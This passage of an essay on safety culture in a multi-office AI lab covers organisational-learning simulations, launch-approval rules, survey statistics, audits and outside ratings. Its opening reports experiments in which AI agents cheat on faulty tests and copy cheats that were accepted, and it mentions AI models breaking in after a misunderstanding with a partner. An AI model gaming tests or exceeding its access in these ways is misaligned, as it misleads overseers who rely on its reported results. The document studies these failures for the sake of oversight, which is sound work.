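The analogy with people is weakest on memory. An adviser who learns a bad habit takes it to the next client and employer. In Vaid's experiments, when agents moved on to a second problem without starting a new conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among those whose record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A lab can therefore get rid of much of a bad habit by starting a new session, unless the habit has entered a shared record or the data used to train the next model.

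Agents in these experiments also had no career to protect. A trader who read that a colleague had been penalised for the same trick would probably hesitate, while two-thirds of the agents copied it anyway. A team of agents is often many copies of one model, so its members may share a weakness that a mixed group of people would not. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour could therefore be correlated across copies.

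The choice of model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

### The same instructions in every office

Agents may well make a lab's standards more uniform. In the earlier example, a newcomer with four contacts had only a 35% chance of seeing enough colleagues follow a new norm to adopt it. But a lab can tell its agents to report every missing log by adding one line to their shared instructions, and the agents in London and San Francisco will all have it within minutes, regardless of seating or office attendance. Agents also don't get tired at the end of a 90-hour week. Anthropic compared code that agents wrote for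 employees with code the same employees wrote themselves in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers later deleted or reversed the two about equally often, so handing over the work had not visibly lowered code quality by this measure.

But all the agents in Vaid's experiments had the same instruction not to cheat, and the share that broke it ranged from almost none to almost all, depending largely on what else they read. Agents in two offices could have the same instructions and still work from different records. If the London team's code contains shortcuts that a faulty test once accepted, agents there may keep copying them while agents in San Francisco do not. The London office would then have a local norm again, even though no person had taught it. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest warnings reach the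 team before that happens.

Uniform standards also produce uniform mistakes. Suppose three offices each check a model before launch, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a missing log. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%.$$

If all three offices rely on copies of one agent with the same instructions and blind spot, the risk could be as high as 20%. The lab could reduce it by using a different model in one office, or by having an engineer there read some of the runs before seeing the agent's verdict.

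## How much should offices agree, and how can a lab measure it?

People can share a blind spot, just as copies of one AI agent can. If every newcomer learns from the same veterans that a gap in a log is harmless, a lab can open another office without gaining anyone who would question that belief. Some disagreement between offices is therefore worth keeping. Two simulations of how organisations learn give an idea of how much, though neither was about safety.

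### Fifty people and thirty facts

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploitation, which is getting better at what an organisation already knows, from exploration, which is trying alternatives that may turn out worse. Organisations have to do both, and to study the balance he simulated an organisation of 50 people in a world of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. People start with random beliefs about some of the facts and no belief about the others. The organisation has a "code", the official beliefs in its rules and norms, which starts out blank.

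Two things happen in each round:

- *People learn from the code.* Where the code differs from a person's belief, the person adopts the official view with probability $p_1$, which represents how quickly the organisation socialises its members.
- *The code changes to match the best-informed people*, meaning those who are right about more facts than the code is. If those who disagree with it on some fact outnumber the rest by $k$, it changes with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$. With $p_2=0.5$ and a margin of three, that is 87.5%.

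People in the model never check facts. They adopt beliefs from the code, and the code is updated from their beliefs, until they all agree, whether or not they are right. March ran each setting 80 times and found that the organisation ended up knowing more when its members adopted the code slowly. It knew the most when the code changed quickly and the people changed slowly. The code can improve only by incorporating beliefs from people who disagree with it, so an organisation that converts its newcomers at once loses any knowledge they had that it lacked.

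A mix of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly. An engineer who keeps questioning what colleagues call a known glitch is in much the same position, helping the group more than themselves.

Moderate turnover also improved the code when socialisation was fast, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the simulation, similarly found that a low level of turnover offsets the harm from fast socialisation.

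The benefit was largest when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each round, so about three facts changed every five rounds. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then decayed until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and no one could correct it. Replacing a tenth of the members each round prevented this. March warned that recruits help much less if the organisation picks people who already share its beliefs. A fast-growing lab that hires people who share its values, as the arithmetic of doubling seemed to support, therefore loses some of its ability to notice when those values are out of date.

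### A few links between groups

In March's model, members learn from one another only through the code. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the code and let people copy colleagues who were doing better. They arranged people in groups of seven, then redirected a share of the links at random to people in other groups. They also made the problem harder by putting beliefs in blocks of five and giving a person no score for a block unless all five were right.

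The organisation did best when about 10% of links crossed between groups, meaning each group redirected roughly two of its 21 internal links. With more cross-links, people learned faster but settled on a worse answer, because early successes crowded out ideas that needed more time. The average score was about 36.7 out of 100 when everybody was linked to everybody else, and close to zero when the groups had no contact.

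The failure of isolated groups is easy to reproduce with a little arithmetic. A belief takes one of three values at random, so a person starts with a given block right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^5 \approx 0.4\%.$$

The chance that at least one person in a group of seven has the right answer is about 3%. Among the 280 people in the main description of the model, it is 68%. (An appendix gives 1,000 people, which would make it 98%.) Someone in the organisation usually has the right answer, but an isolated group will probably never see it.

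The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, reports that moderate linking still worked best when the problem's difficulty, the pace of change and staff turnover varied. In the model, cutting groups off completely did more harm than linking everyone. Remote work tends to isolate groups within a company, as it did at Microsoft, so too little contact is probably a greater risk than too much for a lab with several offices.

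In both simulations, people can tell who is doing better. In an AI lab, nobody may know which office judges odd test runs well until something goes wrong. The simulations also measure the organisation's average knowledge, which a bad idea lowers only slightly while people are trying it out. With safety, a bad idea from a single office may reach the public.

In a second model in March's article, which covers competition between organisations, unpredictable performance raises the chance of finishing first among many rivals, while reliable performance lowers the chance of finishing last. A lab looking for better ways to judge danger wants at least one very good result, so variety between offices helps. For the basic duties that prevent a disaster, it wants every office to perform reliably.

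### Who gets to say yes?

Offices could share a duty to report problems and stop work but still judge risks differently. If a model switched off its log, every office would report the run and pause the launch. Engineers in San Francisco might then test whether the model hides other actions, while those in London look for a fault in the logging software. Each office would write down its view before reading the others'.

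One objection to letting offices differ is that people can take risky work to the most relaxed one. In *Leading Indicators of Safety In Virtual Organizations*, Grabowski (2006) repeats a warning from her earlier work with Roberts that risk can migrate between the members of a scattered organisation, and adds that this makes the risk hard to identify. For example, a team that expects London to worry about a missing log could ask Tokyo to approve the launch.

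Different judgements can help or harm, depending on who has to agree. In the earlier example, three offices working independently each had a 20% chance of missing a danger. Suppose each office also blocks 10% of safe models.

| Rule for approving a launch | Dangerous model approved | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All offices apply one shared judgement | 20% | 10% |
| Any one office can approve | 49% | 0.1% |
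| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |

Variety among offices more than doubles the danger if a team can choose its office, because the chance that at least one office makes the mistake rises from 20% to $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. If two offices have to agree, the same variety roughly halves the danger and also blocks fewer safe models. Before letting its offices differ, a lab should decide how many of them must agree.

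The improvement shrinks if the offices share a blind spot. Three reviews also take longer than one, particularly across eight time zones. A lab might reserve three reviews for decisions it cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

### An average that hides three offices

To find out whether its offices share the duty to report, a lab can start by surveying safety climate, which is what staff say about the priority safety gets in practice. Climate level is the average answer, and climate strength is how closely people agree. An office can have a strong climate at a low level if everybody there agrees that safety gets low priority.

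A common measure of agreement is

$$r_{wg}=1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the answers in a group and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that random answers would have. On a five-point scale, random answers are on average $(4+1+0+1+4)/5=2$ squared points from the middle, so $\sigma^2=2$. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random answers give about 0. If half the staff answer 1 and the other half answer 5, the result is negative.

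Suppose a lab asks ten people in each of three offices whether their team would delay a launch to explain an odd test run.

| | Average answer | Variance | Agreement ($r_{wg}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Tokyo | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| London | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Whole company | 3.8 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

An executive who sees only the last row would find a decent average and fair agreement, but would miss the 1.2-point gap between San Francisco and London. The row happens to describe Tokyo quite well.

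A second statistic, the intraclass correlation, shows how much of the variation between people goes with their office:

$$\text{ICC}(1)=\frac{MSB-MSW}{MSB+(k-1)MSW}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of people per office, and $MSW$, the mean square within offices, is the average variance inside them. $MSB$, the mean square between offices, is $k$ times the variance of the three office averages. That variance is $(0.6^2+0^2+0.6^2)/2=0.36$, so $MSB=3.6$ and

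$$\text{ICC}(1)=\frac{3.6-0.5}{3.6+9\times0.5}\approx0.38.$$

Differences between offices account for about 38% of the variation. If the offices did not really differ, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand.

*Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* explains that researchers often use such statistics to justify combining individual answers into a group score. In this example, the statistics would support a separate score for each office and count against a single company-wide score.

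The agreement figure depends heavily on which pattern of answers counts as random. People who fill in a survey without thinking may avoid the bottom of the scale. If they tick 3, 4 or 5 equally often, $\sigma^2$ falls from 2 to 0.67, and agreement in each office falls from 0.75 to 0.25 although no answer has changed. A lab should choose the random pattern it will use as a benchmark before it sees the results.

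Grouping people by office may also be wrong when teams span offices. Someone in London who works all day with colleagues in San Francisco could have learned either office's norms. The lab can calculate the intraclass correlation once by office and once by team, and see which is larger.

The questions should separate duties from judgement. Staff should give high scores when asked whether they would report an odd run the day before a launch, and the intraclass correlation should be near zero. Some difference between offices is healthy when staff judge how serious a particular run is. O'Neill (2017) notes in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* that agreement statistics suit any rating by experts, so a lab could ask engineers in every office to rate the seriousness of the same anonymous case.

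Managers can game a survey by reminding staff, just before it opens, that a bad score will lead to an unwelcome review. Survey averages can also reveal one person's answer. If ten people in an office average 3.2, their answers total 32. If a newcomer joins and the next average is 3.0, the total is 33, so the newcomer probably answered 1. A lab can prevent this by publishing averages only for larger groups, but then it may have none to publish for a small office.

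### What tanker crews can measure before an accident

Accident counts are a lagging indicator because they change only after someone gets hurt. A leading indicator changes before an accident and can help predict it. Grabowski points out that even years of low accident rates do not prove that an organisation is controlling its risks. The argument for leading indicators is even stronger for AI labs, which have few serious accidents to count.

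In 2004 Grabowski and her colleagues began a pilot study of American oil tankers. They asked managers at a shipping company what makes a fleet safe and turned the answers into 13 hypotheses at three levels. For the company, the factors included careful hiring and a formal system for learning. For the ship, they included communication and feedback, and for the individual sailor, anonymous reporting and the power to act. The researchers planned to measure these factors with surveys and records, then test whether they were associated with fewer accidents, near misses and faults found by port inspectors.

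The 2006 manuscript describes this design but reports no results, and it acknowledges that leading indicators had shown very little ability to predict accidents in any industry. For scattered organisations it adds five more factors, including trust and communication "at the interfaces", where one member hands work to another. Grabowski expected these factors to be hard to measure. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, which followed a misunderstanding with an outside partner, suggest that the interfaces are worth examining.

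The measures suggested earlier for AI labs, such as planting odd runs and timing how long each office takes to ask about one, are leading indicators, but it takes time to get clear results from them. If one office noticed 16 of its 20 planted runs and another noticed 10 of 20, the difference could still be due to chance.

Staff can game any such number. Engineers who know the lab is timing them can post "looking into this" within a minute and then do nothing. The tanker study treats near misses as a bad outcome, so a crew could improve its record by not reporting them. The time stamps also reduce privacy, because they show what each engineer was doing and when, and planted runs can feel like a trap. The lab can reduce both problems by telling staff in advance that it plants runs and by reporting the results by office, never by name.

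### Letting outsiders look

Nuclear plants have used visiting assessors for decades. *Affirmative safety* describes how teams of international experts working for the IAEA read documents, interview and survey staff, watch them carry out procedures, and examine the site's past decisions. Among other things, they assess whether leaders are committed to safety, whether employees understand the risks, and how much money and time the plant gives to safety.

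Visiting assessors can compare offices better than a survey can, because the same people ask the same questions in each place. They could give staff in London and San Francisco the missing-log case, ask what they would do next, and check the answers against what each office did the last time this happened. Home workers are harder to assess because they have no shared office to observe, though assessors could join their calls.

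An office that knows when assessors will visit can tidy its records, rehearse its staff and put forward its most articulate engineers. Assessors should probably give more weight to past decisions than to interviews, because interviews are easier to rehearse. Assessments also put staff privacy at risk, since managers may recognise who said what, especially in a small office. The lab also has to show outsiders its commercial secrets.

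AI labs may soon have more such visitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who visits only the head office would learn little about the other offices.

### Reading culture from emails

A lab could also measure culture without asking anybody anything. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, whose study of a technology company linked employees' language to dismissals and resignations, sorted the words in each person's emails into categories such as negations and swearing. They then compared the emails a person sent with those the person received. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of category $c$ in the two sets, and $m_c$ is the average of the two shares, the distance between them is

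$$D=\frac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\frac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets have identical proportions in each category and 1 when they have no category in common. A smaller distance counts as a better cultural fit. A lab could apply the same formula to the messages of two offices and track whether the distance grows over several years, in more detail than any annual survey could.

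The method measures style, so it would pick up differences between British and American manners along with any difference in values. It is also becoming less reliable, because if staff in every office use the same AI model to draft their messages, the offices will sound alike whatever their staff believe. A person can also get a good score by imitating the boss's writing style.

Email analysis also invades privacy more than any of the other methods. Even if software only counts words, the employer is processing every message its staff send, and people who know this may discuss their doubts on private phones instead. Scoring individuals would be worse, because it would give managers a list of the people who fit in least. The list would include March's slow learners, and it might include the engineer who keeps asking about odd runs. A lab that uses this method should calculate scores only for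 whole offices and delete the rest of the data.

### Grades from outside

Some organisations rate AI labs from public evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
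| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F |

When the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, its indicator closest to safety culture is whether staff feel able to report concerns safely, judged by leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. This is one of four indicators in the governance area, and the overall grade is the average of six areas. If the experts weighted the four indicators equally, reporting culture would make up about 4% of the overall grade. The institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

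Meta's result shows why the indicator is still useful. The experts thought its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They recommended that Meta make its culture match its policy.

The index is better at recording what leaders do in public. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. Staff in every office can read about this on the same day, and Schein would expect them to learn more from it than from the company's written values.

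A company can raise its grade by publishing better documents and by answering the institute's survey, since participation is an indicator. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey this time. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which measures whether it agrees with a policy more than how careful it is.

Other ratings cover only the models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. A developer could game it by training a model on similar tests. The index doesn't invade employees' privacy, but a model can refuse every dangerous request in the test even if nobody at the lab that built it asks about missing logs.

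Ratings of companies also don't intrude on most employees' privacy, because they rely on public documents and the company's own answers. But if a rating uses evidence from people who speak out, a manager may recognise them from the details.
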